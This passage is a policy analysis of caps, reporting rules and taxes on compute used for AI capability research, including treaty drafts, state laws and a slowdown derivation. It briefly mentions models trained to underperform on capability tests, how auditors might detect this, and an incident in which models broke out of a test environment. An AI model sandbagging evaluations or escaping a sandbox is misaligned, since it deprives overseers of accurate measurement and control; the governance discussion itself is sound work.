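The rule would also have to specify whose efficiency gains lower a ceiling. If each developer's ceiling falls with its own gains, an improvement gives the developer no extra research labour. It will still want the improvement, which makes serving customers cheaper, but it will be tempted to hide it to keep its ceiling from falling. If all ceilings fall as the industry's average efficiency rises, an innovator keeps part of the benefit. For example, if one of four equal developers triples its efficiency, the average rises 1.5-fold and every ceiling falls by a third. The innovator ends up with twice its old research labour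 and its rivals with two-thirds of theirs, so the rivals would complain, with some justification.

Standard tasks also become less reliable as a measure of efficiency over time. Developers will train on problems that resemble the test, so the computing power needed for the test will fall faster than the computing power needed for real research. And when agents solve a problem that none could solve a year earlier, there is no earlier figure to compare with the new one.

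A regulator could track how capable AI models become instead of measuring efficiency. AI Futures Project proposes adjusting compute allocations according to a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Government evaluators or approved outsiders would test each company's internal models, preferably with some private benchmarks, and the limit would tighten if scores rose too quickly. The regulator wouldn't need to know whether better chips, software or ideas had caused the rise.

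A company could train its models to underperform on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning a model on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of such training. A company could also delay finishing a model until after a test, which would be harder to call cheating.

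The index would be slow and noisy even if every company were honest. It registers an advance only after someone has built the model. Even with deep access to Anthropic, METR could only narrow the acceleration to between 1.3 and 3 times. A rule that cut a ceiling of 100,000 chips in proportion to the acceleration could therefore set the new ceiling anywhere from 77,000 to 33,000 chips. Measurements can also conflict on whether there is any acceleration. Epoch AI's benchmarking had shown none as of August. In November, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised METR as finding that Anthropic's progress on Epoch's index had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025.

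Anthropic already has a threshold of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. The company crosses the threshold when capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that the company had probably crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the report. If a legal cap depended on such a threshold, someone other than the company would need to decide whether the company had crossed it.

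The remaining option is periodic review by an expert body, which could use all of this evidence and notice when the old measurements no longer make sense. Epoch AI argues that regular updates could adjust a training threshold for ordinary algorithmic progress, but not for a change in how developers build models. A cap on research compute would have the same problem if, for example, agents began to design experiments so well that they needed half as many experiments.

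Developers could time their announcements around the reviews. If efficiency triples each year, a company that reveals an improvement just after a half-yearly review could get up to 1.7 times as much labour under the same cap before the next one. Erben and colleagues expect similar strategic disclosure with training thresholds, whether regulators review them on fixed dates, assess them continuously, or tie them automatically to the largest known training run. They lean towards continuous assessment because permanent staff would build up expertise, though companies would face more uncertainty.

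None of these methods seems good enough alone. The best combination would probably be a published schedule that experts with access to the companies' logs correct at least twice a year. Auditors can measure token output from the logs, but the experts would have to judge q.

### How existing rules change their numbers

The European Union has the most developed procedure for adjusting a compute threshold, but the threshold applies to training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed capable enough to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. Article 51(3) provides for the European Commission to update the threshold as technology develops, through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

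The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study by Erben and colleagues, who are outside experts and do not speak for the Commission. They write that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a smaller training run can produce the same capabilities. One reason to raise it is that society may have learned to cope with those capabilities. Another is that the regulator may have too few staff to oversee the hundreds of models that might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, which could make raising it necessary. On balance they recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year.

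That recommendation makes sense for a threshold meant to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the threshold has to rise to keep out older models. A cap meant to hold research at a given level has to fall as inference becomes more efficient, because the same computing power can then do more research. A regulator that copied the European procedure for a cap would therefore need to change its purpose as well as its numbers. A reporting threshold for research inference could rise or fall, depending on whether the government wants to monitor the largest users or everyone who can run a dangerous amount of research.

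Some of the procedural advice applies directly to a cap. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish projected ranges for future thresholds, because developers plan training runs months ahead, and that they allow emergency changes after a breakthrough. They also ask whether regulators could pay for their own experiments, because only the companies can afford to measure algorithmic efficiency at the largest scales.

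Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year and recommends changes, but the legislature decides whether to make them.

The MIRI draft would allow the fastest changes. The head of its technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The body would learn when to act by testing models trained within the limits and by watching for new prompting methods that make old models perform better. The Council would also hold a review conference every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues say may be too long. If efficiency tripled every year, it would rise 27-fold between conferences.

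Scher and colleagues think the draft can withstand pressure to relax the limits, because any lasting change needs the consent of both the United States and China. But either country could also veto tightening. A fixed cap allows more research as efficiency improves, so a deadlock would favour whichever country wanted looser limits. A treaty could avoid this by lowering the cap automatically unless both countries agreed to stop the reductions.

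### Overhang

Tightening a cap has a drawback that grows over time. While the cap is in force, chip makers keep building chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. This widens the overhang, which is the gap between what developers do and what they could do without the cap. If the cap ended, developers could close much of that gap quickly.

To see the effect of indexing at the illustrative rates, suppose that 100,000 chips are a certain share of a developer's fleet when the limit starts, and that the developer returns to that share when the limit ends two years later.

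| Rule for two years | Chips allowed at the end | Growth in labour under the limit | Jump when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold labour constant | 11,111 | none | 56-fold |
| Let labour double each year | 44,444 | 4-fold | 14-fold |
| Keep the ceiling at 100,000 | 100,000 | 9-fold | 6-fold |
| Keep the share constant | 625,000 | 56-fold | none |

In every row, the growth under the limit multiplied by the jump at the end is about 56. If the limit doesn't affect chip production or algorithms, indexing can only shift growth between the period under the limit and the jump at the end.

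*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* uses this problem to argue against short pauses. The essay assumes that time is most valuable in a "critical window", when models are capable enough for researchers to study the dangers directly but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens only postpones the window, and may shorten it, because developers come out of the pause with better chips and algorithms and pass through the window faster.

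The essay therefore argues for a cap that starts before the window, rises slowly and lasts until preparations are complete. The gradual rise uses up some of the overhang. This also helps enforcement, because a large overhang makes exceeding the cap easier and more rewarding.

A slowly rising cap on capability can require a falling cap on chips. In the table, letting research labour double each year means cutting the chip cap from 100,000 to 44,444 in two years. If the regulator instead raised the chip cap by 20% a year, labour would grow 3.6-fold each year. The regulator can resolve much of the apparent conflict between raising and tightening a cap by specifying whether it means chips or research.

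AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises doubts about how much developers would catch up. A developer learns from each generation of models how to build the next, so a very large training run would go less well if the company had skipped the smaller run before it. Revenue, investment and hiring also depend on recent progress. These doubts apply less to research agents, which could move onto freed chips at once, but even a large team of agents would need time to run the experiments the company had missed.

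The overhang may also grow more slowly under a long limit. The essay notes that lower demand for chips would slow hardware progress, which depends on experience and economies of scale. That effect would probably be small if developers used their other chips to serve customers, as the share-cap proposals intend. Slowing software progress is a more promising way to limit the overhang. Lifland warns that delaying only training runs would let unused software progress accumulate, and that China could steal it. A cap on all capability research has an advantage over a training threshold because it would also slow the discovery of those software improvements.

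### The case for tightening

Scher and colleagues worry more about losing the ability to enforce a limit than about the limit ending. If training efficiency triples every year, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch shrinks by two-thirds each year. The draft's threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring them unacceptable. Efficiency can also jump suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress.

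This is one reason they would rather set thresholds too low than too high. A rising cap would let developers discover more of the methods that make enforcement harder. The essay's remedy for a growing overhang is to let capabilities advance a little faster, which could therefore make the problem worse if it also speeds up efficiency research.

Whether overhang should deter a regulator from tightening a limit depends mostly on how the limit is likely to end. AI Impacts points out that overhang matters only if developers evade the limit or governments suddenly reverse it. A court could strike the rule down, a new government could repeal it, or a foreign breakthrough could cause a panic. An American limit that Congress might repeal after the next election should rise gradually, because a sudden end is quite likely. An international agreement with good inspections could be tighter, although its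 collapse would be more dangerous. AI Futures Project expects more unused compute to build up under an international agreement than under domestic rules. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to keep that compute from powering a sudden race if the agreement broke down.

The essay accepts that a full pause could be right in some cases. Danger might appear without warning at some level of capability, or preparation might take so long that only a complete stop would provide enough time. In either case, the regulator would hold labour constant or cut it, and would need a very good plan for when the limit ended.

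### Conditions for ending a limit

Treaties offer little guidance on when a limit has achieved its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental agreements and found none with specific criteria for ending once it had succeeded. The agreements mostly set a duration or explain how a dissatisfied country may leave.

Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in July, ranks four criteria for judging possible conditions. From most to least important, a condition should reflect whether the danger has really fallen, leave countries enough control over their own policy, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties.

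A fixed end date for a research cap is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger, and developers would prepare for it, for example by stockpiling chips and queuing up experiments. A period without AI accidents would be better evidence of safety, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. Safe behaviour by today's restricted models would also be weak evidence that stronger models are safe.

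Progress in safety comes closest to the real goal. Scher and colleagues would want alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to have a record of success lasting years. They would also want expert consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Finke considers how a treaty could turn such conditions into tests. For example, countries could require a capable model that produces no harmful output while well-paid testers attack it for a fixed time. Passing such a test would be encouraging but not sufficient. In one existing test, nobody broke all ten cases in 3,000 hours of attempts, but several people did so within five days of the challenge opening to the public.

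Finke recommends postponing the choice because nobody can yet write good conditions. Governments would sign a five-year agreement and set up an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If they couldn't agree on its proposals after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with 12 months in the MIRI draft.

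Finke designed this plan for a limit on training compute, and some of it doesn't transfer to a cap on research. The four months are based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, since Finke reasons that a country outside the agreement would need at least that long to catch up. A developer under a research cap already has the chips and could assign them to agents the same day. The five-year term is also a problem, because if efficiency tripled each year, it would rise 243-fold before governments met to choose between an extension and an abrupt end. Finke envisages raising the training limit gradually as countries meet the conditions, and a research cap would need gradual increases even more.

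Larsen and Dean plan for a much shorter-lived cap. They think their 15% cap might gain a year, which would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to prepare a more durable regime. Under that plan, the cap should stay in place until its replacement is ready.

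## Reporting, approval or prohibition

A threshold has no effect unless a law sets a consequence for crossing it. Suppose developer A uses 280,000 of its 2 million H100-equivalents for capability research. It wants to move another 80,000 from serving customers to research, mostly to run research agents and their experiments. The legal threshold is 300,000, or 15% of its fleet.

If the law requires only a report, A moves the chips and tells the regulator. If it requires approval, A can use 20,000 of the chips immediately but has to apply for the other 60,000. Under a tax, A uses all 80,000 and pays for those above the threshold. Under a prohibition, A has to stop at 300,000 chips. Its research would then be about 9% slower than with 360,000, under the square-root relationship that Gan assumes.

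| Rule | What the regulator has to know | If the threshold is too low | If the threshold is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | How many chips do research | Officials read reports about harmless research | Officials learn of dangerous research late |
| Approval | Whether the extra research is safe | Harmless applications clog the queue | Dangerous research needs no permission |
| Tax | What the research is worth to A, and what harm it might do | Harmless research costs more | Dangerous research goes untaxed |
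| Prohibition | Where severe danger begins | Useful research stops | The rule gives no protection |

The rules also differ in how fast the regulator has to act. Under a reporting rule, the regulator doesn't have to decide anything before A goes ahead. Under a tax, it has to decide only when the rate is out of date. Under a prohibition, it has to make a good decision in advance and then detect violations quickly, because A could use the extra 60,000 chips for months before an audit found them.

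An approval rule is the most demanding because the developer must wait for a decision on every application. If A's 60,000 chips stood idle for 30 days, the wait would cost $86 million at $2 per chip-hour, although A would more likely keep using them to serve customers. The bigger problem is that the application becomes outdated during the review. Emberson found that coding-agent use at OpenAI was doubling roughly every month. If A's use grew that fast, A would want eight times as many agents by the end of a three-month review.

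Errors in the audit also matter more under a prohibition. On the cautious reading of Larsen and Dean's estimate, the error for a fleet of A's size is 120,000 chips, twice the amount by which A wants to exceed the threshold. Under a reporting rule, A could correct a mistake with a new filing, but to fine A for breaking a prohibition, the regulator would have to prove the violation in court.

### What the law already requires

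Whether existing laws apply to a developer depends mostly on how much compute it used to train a model, so moving chips from serving customers to research triggers no new duty. No law in force appears to require developers to report how much compute they use for research inference.

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, comes closest to the subject. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The default schedule is every three months, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill.

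A summary of risk can leave out quantities, so a developer could double the number of its research agents and report only that it still considers the risk low. The words "any assessment" cover the assessments a company has made but don't specify how many it must make. The California State Assembly's committee analysis lists several late amendments that weakened the bill, including one that removed a provision on risk assessments for models that developers use internally.

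Another amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That may be enough to make a company file a report, but it would be far too small to enforce a cap. At $2 per chip-hour, A's extra 60,000 chips cost about $120,000 an hour to run, so a $1 million fine would equal about eight hours of their use. A cap would need fines that grow with the number of excess chip-hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes almost the same duty as California's, with summaries due every three months to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a report of a critical safety incident must also state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

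New York gives developers 72 hours to report such an incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, has a section on rulemaking authority that might let the new office ask for more detail without another vote. Companies would probably challenge a demand for their compute records, though.

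Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These auditors would be well placed to check compute figures too. IFP's review, published the month after Illinois's governor signed the law, found that federal and state law require minimal public disclosure of how companies automate their research, including how they divide their compute. It adds that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment.

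European law requires more information about computation. Developers must document the compute they used to train a general-purpose model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the EU AI Act requires companies to disclose information directly to regulators, while California requires them to publish more. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, quotes the Act's definition of training compute, which includes all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as generating synthetic data.

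That definition, read literally, might cover an agent that invents a better way to train the next model. But regulators use the count to decide which models exceed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It gives one total for each model and doesn't show how A divides its chips. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover agents built on an unreleased model.

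The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a documentation form with an entry for how much computation a model needs for a benchmark amount of inference. An official could combine that figure with a count of research chips, which isn't on the form, to estimate how many tokens A's agents produce.

US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold that any government put into effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required owners of clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second (the number Aguirre later chose as a speed limit) to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Officials would have learned roughly how many chips A owned, but not how many it used for research. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

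Two bills in Congress would restore some federal reporting. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have developers send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 would cover internal models that have proved able to materially speed up or automate AI research. A's agents might qualify even if it ran only a few. As IFP describes them, neither bill would have developers report the number of chips involved.

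### Starting with reports

The best argument for starting with reports is that nobody outside the companies knows how much research inference is ordinary. A legislator who chose 300,000 chips today would be guessing. A year of reports would show how many companies that number would cover and how fast each is approaching it. Mistakes in setting a reporting threshold would also do little harm. If the threshold were three times too low, some companies would file unnecessary forms, but no research would be lost.

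*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* supports this use of thresholds, though it discusses training compute. It argues that compute is too crude a measure of risk to determine what a company may do, so a threshold should select cases for closer review. It also suggests that courts could treat compute as evidence that a harm was foreseeable. If A had reported 360,000 research chips and its agents then damaged someone else's systems, a plaintiff could use the report to argue that A should have taken more care.

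Larsen and Dean put audited disclosure first and the cap second, and IFP wants much of the same information. Its list includes breakdowns of actual compute use and the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. But it wants companies to share these figures voluntarily, and would reserve legal mandates for information about how they manage risk.

Voluntary disclosure seems a mistake for compute breakdowns. A company far below any likely threshold loses nothing by publishing its breakdown, but one close to a threshold has a good reason to stop, and its figures are the ones the government needs. IFP's own plan depends on someone noticing that a company has crossed a threshold, which is hard to do if the company can withhold its figures.

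The main objection to reports is that they don't slow anyone down, because A has already moved its chips to research by the time anyone reads about it. Leicht doubts that periodic reporting amounts to continuous oversight, and asks what could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Public reports might even speed up a race, because a rival that sees A's research share rise may decide to match it.

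Legislators could answer part of this objection with tiers, in which a company first reports, then needs approval, and finally has to stop. The gap between tiers determines how much warning the regulator gets. Suppose companies must report research inference above 5% of the fleet and may not exceed 15%. If a company's share doubled every month, it would go from the reporting threshold to the cap in about seven weeks, and the whole increase could happen between two quarterly reports. With a reporting threshold of 1.5%, it would take a little over three months to go from the threshold to the cap.

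So a low reporting tier is worth the extra paperwork, and developers above it should probably report at least monthly. Larsen and Dean suggest fortnightly disclosures, which would give the regulator three reports during those seven weeks.

### A plan that waits for a threshold

IFP's plan adds guidelines, prepared in advance, for responding to the reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the Department of Commerce, would write them with public input from AI companies, chip makers and outside evaluators. The guidelines would describe how much risk is unacceptable when AI systems do AI research, how much human oversight that research needs, and how a company should divide its resources between capability research and safety. They would also explain how to move researchers and chips to other work without ruining the company.

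If A crossed one of the thresholds, the government would consider ways to move some of A's 360,000 chips to customers, new applications, safety research or defences against what the new models can do. IFP prefers incentives to orders, and suggests elsewhere in its report that CAISI could subsidise computing power for companies' safety teams.

Setting thresholds in advance is attractive because people who disagree about the future can accept the same rule. Those who think automated research will never cause a dangerous jump in capability give up little by agreeing, since they expect the threshold to stay uncrossed, while those who expect the jump soon get a plan before the emergency. IFP also says that deliberately paced automated research could still bring much faster progress than today's.

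IFP's plan doesn't propose a number for its thresholds. They would measure the risk of particular research activities, so a chip count could be only one input. The plan also doesn't recommend that the government or the companies commit to following the guidelines. If A crossed a threshold, officials would consider a response, and A could keep adding chips while they did. Incentives might not work either, because a company that thinks it is close to automating AI research will value its chips far above any subsidy a small agency can pay.

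IFP accepts some of these weaknesses because it thinks the evidence doesn't yet justify a slowdown. It wants policies that have few downsides or clear benefits even if automated research turns out to be harmless. The guidelines do well by that standard because writing them commits nobody to anything. Legislators could strengthen them by attaching one or two automatic consequences, such as weekly reports and an outside audit within days of a developer crossing the threshold, while leaving the decision about reallocation to officials.

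### Permission and favouritism

Requiring approval lets a regulator distinguish between good and bad reasons for crossing the threshold. If a developer wanted 60,000 more chips to test a safer design, an official could approve the project, whereas a flat prohibition would block it along with any other capability research above the threshold.

Many proposals ask the company for a safety case, an argument that its model is safe, to help the official decide. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in principle, what a convincing safety case would look like for a model that could do serious harm. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to let progress continue. Westover expects that companies would probably carry on dangerously with official approval.

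Westover mainly criticises rules that require a company to have a safety case before it deploys a model. Permission for research compute would be needed earlier, so requiring it would avoid the complaint that such rules slow companies down too late. The problem of judgement would remain, and might be worse, because A would have to predict the results of research using 60,000 more chips.

The other danger is favouritism. An administration could approve a friendly company's application in two days and delay a critic's for two months. AI Futures Project raises this concern about risk assessments, which it considers more sensitive to government malice than compute limits. A compute limit applies equally to every frontier company, so officials can't use it to punish one they dislike. IFP similarly asks policymakers to avoid any regulatory apparatus that is easy to misuse.

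The difference is only partial, because someone still has to decide whether A's work on a more truthful model counts as capability research, how many H100s a newer chip equals, and which companies the rule exempts. A hostile regulator could use any of those decisions against A. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help in both cases. An approval rule would also need a deadline and a default outcome if the regulator doesn't answer. The two versions of the MIRI treaty show that drafters with the same goals can disagree about whether an unanswered request is approved or denied.

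### Calero's layers

Felipe Calero's June essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on research compute and a progressive tax on compute used below the cap. A company would pay no tax on its first block of compute, then more tax on each additional unit than on the one before.

The essay gives no rates, so this example uses invented ones to show how the layers fit together. Suppose the tax on each additional chip rises steadily from zero at 100,000 chips to $2 per hour at the cap of 300,000, where it doubles the cost of that chip. Developer A, which starts with 280,000 chips, would pay about $1.4 billion a year in tax on top of $4.9 billion for the chips. Developer B, with 30,000 research chips, would pay no tax.

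Whether A stays at 280,000 depends on what research is worth to it. If an extra research chip brings A $3.50 an hour, A will add chips until cost and tax together reach $3.50, which happens at 250,000. The tax would then lead A to cut back its research without an order from the regulator. If better agents later raise the value to $7, A would pay the highest rate, and only the cap would stop it from adding more chips.

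Calero accepts that the tax weakens in this way. As AI improves, companies become willing to pay more and so use more compute, which slows the growth of the overhang but also means the tax restrains them less. By choosing a tax over a cap, the regulator gives up certainty about the quantity of compute but gains certainty about the cost, which also helps the industry. At these rates, A would know that it could never owe more than about $1.75 billion a year, whereas a cap set far too low might do damage that nobody had predicted.

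The essay sets a separate limit on single training runs partly in case A cheats. A could try to relabel research as customer inference, and thousands of small experiments would be hard to find, but one enormous training run would be hard to disguise. For the broader total, Calero would count any computing power or paid model access that the company controls and whose output benefits its research. That would include A's engineers' use of a rival's model, which Larsen and Dean's disclosures could miss, though the auditor would have to convert the bill from dollars into operations.

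The essay also suggests that a government could decide when to use these tools against runaway automated research by watching several signs together: how much AI multiplies researchers' productivity, what percentage of compute goes to internal research, and how fast test scores rise. Before using the tools, the regulator would therefore need some of the same figures that a reporting rule would require.

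### Caps and taxes when the harm is unknown

Calero assigns caps to harms that arrive suddenly, such as a loss of control over AI, and taxes to harms that grow smoothly, such as disruption that society needs time to adjust to. The reasoning comes from environmental economics. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is about a regulator who doesn't know how much an activity is worth to the companies doing it. A cap fixes the amount of the activity, while a tax fixes its price and lets companies do more of it if it is worth more than the regulator thought.

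In the simplest version, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

where σ² is the regulator's uncertainty about the activity's value (a variance), c is how quickly the value of one more chip falls as a company adds chips, and b is how quickly the harm from one more chip rises. If b is small, an unexpected 50,000 research chips do little extra damage and a tax is better. If b is larger than c, those chips could be disastrous, and the regulator should fix the quantity.

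Nobody knows how steep the harm from AI research is (b), so the choice between a cap and a tax depends on the average of b's possible values. Suppose c is 1, and there is a 90% chance that b is 0.2 and a 10% chance that it is 20. The average is 2.18, which is greater than c, so a cap is the better choice even though there is a 90% chance that a tax would have been better.

The rule is less reliable if the harm occurs suddenly at an unknown level of compute. Suppose some amount of research compute would set off a catastrophe, and the regulator knows only that it lies between 100,000 and 1.1 million chips, with every point equally likely. Each extra 10,000 chips then adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, whether A already has 200,000 chips or 900,000. Expected harm therefore rises in a straight line even though the actual harm would be sudden, so b is zero and a tax is the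 better choice under the formula.

However, the right tax would be enormous. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, A should pay $100 billion for 10,000 chips that cost about $175 million a year to run. No company would pay that, so the tax would work as a prohibition. Even if there were only a 1% chance that the cliff existed, the tax would be $1 billion, almost six times the cost of the chips. When the possible harm is this large, the choice between a cap and a correctly set tax makes little practical difference. Still, a legislature that might pass a cap is unlikely to pass a 600% tax.

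A better argument for a cap is that the formula treats the value of research and its danger as unrelated, when for research agents they probably rise together. A discovery that made agents twice as good at AI research would make each chip more valuable to A and could also bring a dangerous jump in capability closer. Under a tax, A would respond by adding chips just when more research may be most dangerous. A cap would prevent this, although each existing chip would still do more.

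The suddenness of a harm is by itself a weak reason to prefer a cap when nobody knows where the danger starts. The link between value and danger is a stronger reason, and it also applies to gradual harms from automated research. This link supports Calero's decision to put a cap above the tax.

### Authority and politics

Officials would need only fairly modest powers to collect reports. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information about industries important to national defence. A future president might try a similar order, and a later one could revoke it just as quickly.

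A cap would almost certainly need an act of Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes rules of great economic importance, and a limit on how AI companies use most of their chips would surely qualify. The act would have to define capability research and let an agency set and change the cap, inspect logs and impose fines large enough to deter violations. Congress would also have to pass any tax itself, so letting officials adjust the rate every month would be legally awkward.

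CAISI would be the obvious agency to do the technical work. IFP wants it to have at least $84 million a year, a direct line to senior officials and the power to place staff inside AI companies. IFP had earlier recommended a staff of 184. Running A's extra 60,000 chips for one month would cost about $86 million, slightly more than CAISI's proposed annual budget. IFP expects that managing a response to automated research would take substantially more than $84 million. IFP doesn't ask Congress to let CAISI approve or stop research.

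Leicht thinks the government will try to slow AI in the near future, whether or not a good method exists, because fast progress or further incidents will frighten politicians and China will no longer be enough reason to do nothing. If nobody has prepared something better, Leicht expects politicians to shut down a laboratory or two, ban new models, send all compute to customers, or call in the chief executives and tell them that recursive self-improvement is now illegal.

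In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. IFP has a similar concern about proposals to ban data centres, which would slow research but also take computing power away from every other use.

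Leicht argues that opponents of heavy regulation have a reason to support pacing, because a modest speed limit might keep AI from advancing so fast that a frightened government takes control of the industry. The argument is reasonable but depends on the limit staying modest. Calero describes the opposite worry, that a government with the authority to slow AI will use it even when it has better tools. The essay also gives the case for starting early with a weak version, which would be easier to pass and which officials could tighten later.

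Some of the industry now wants legislation. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for it, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The principles cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The first three concern information and access, which any cap would also need.

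Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A reporting requirement has the best chance of passing, because it needs the least new authority and both supporters and opponents of a cap can use the figures. Leicht would go further and prepare three kinds of measures to use in sequence: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before they continue, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time.

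## How much a cap would slow AI development

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Checking that figure is easier if the slowdown is separated from the delay. A developer that takes 15 months to make five months' progress has slowed down threefold and is delayed by ten months. The slowdown depends mostly on how research uses chips. The delay also depends on how fast the stock of chips grows and how soon the explosion would have happened without the cap.

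### From a cut in compute to a slowdown

Take a developer that loses nine-tenths of its research compute. Its experiments, agents and training runs all shrink tenfold, and its hardware then stays the same. Three quantities describe its progress:

- E is the capability of its best model, measured as the total training behind the model, adjusted for the quality of the software.
- T is the number of operations a year that go into training.
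- S is software efficiency, or how much capability each operation adds.

Capability, E, grows by T × S a year, so its proportional rate of progress is g = T × S ÷ E. Software efficiency, S, grows at a rate of R ÷ S^b, where R is research effort and b describes how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If b is 1, doubling software efficiency halves the rate at which the same research effort improves it.

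Call the size of the cut k, and suppose that it reduces research effort by a factor of n.

1. Training falls k-fold, so progress immediately becomes k times slower.
2. Progress then partly recovers, because software keeps improving while capability barely moves. It settles where capability and software efficiency grow at the same rate.
3. Now compare the developer with an identical one that kept all its chips, at the moment each reaches the same capability. If the slowdown is N, then g is N times lower. Since T is k times lower, S must be k/N times higher. The developer with fewer chips needs better software to get equally far.
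4. Better software is harder to improve, which slows the developer by (k/N)^b on top of the loss of research effort. So N = n × (k/N)^b.

Solving for N gives

N = (n × k^b)^(1/(1+b))

With illustrative inputs of n = 4, b = 1 and k = 10, the slowdown is √40, or about 6.3. Simulations that run many plausible values through a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model give a median slowdown of about six, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today.

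The slowdown depends a good deal on the exponent b. If ideas never became harder to find, b would be zero and the slowdown would equal the loss of research effort, which is fourfold here. If b were very large, the slowdown would approach the full tenfold cut.

A 15% cap would be milder than a tenfold cut. Capability research uses 64% of the fleet in Larsen and Dean's example, so capping it at 15% would cut its compute 4.3-fold. If a tenfold cut reduces research effort fourfold, effort varies roughly with compute^0.6. The 15% cap would then reduce effort by a factor (n) of about 2.4, and the slowdown factor would be about 3.2. Scaling the simulated interval in the same way gives a range from 2.2 to 3.7.

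Other rules of thumb give somewhat smaller slowdowns. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, which also published Parrack's paper, uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. Gan's square-root relationship gives the smallest slowdowns of the three.

| Relationship | Slowdown from a tenfold cut | Slowdown from 64% to 15% |
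|---|---|---|
| Derivation with n = 4 and b = 1 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Fivefold for each tenfold change | 5 | 2.8 |
| Square root | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The derivation assumes that the developer cuts computing power for experiments, agents and training by the same proportion. A company under a real cap would choose the mix of cuts that hurt it least, so it would slow down somewhat less. The derivation also assumes that experiments are the main bottleneck, which is more plausible once agents are plentiful than today. If the cut comes two years before AI fully automates software engineering, the simulated median is closer to five than to six.

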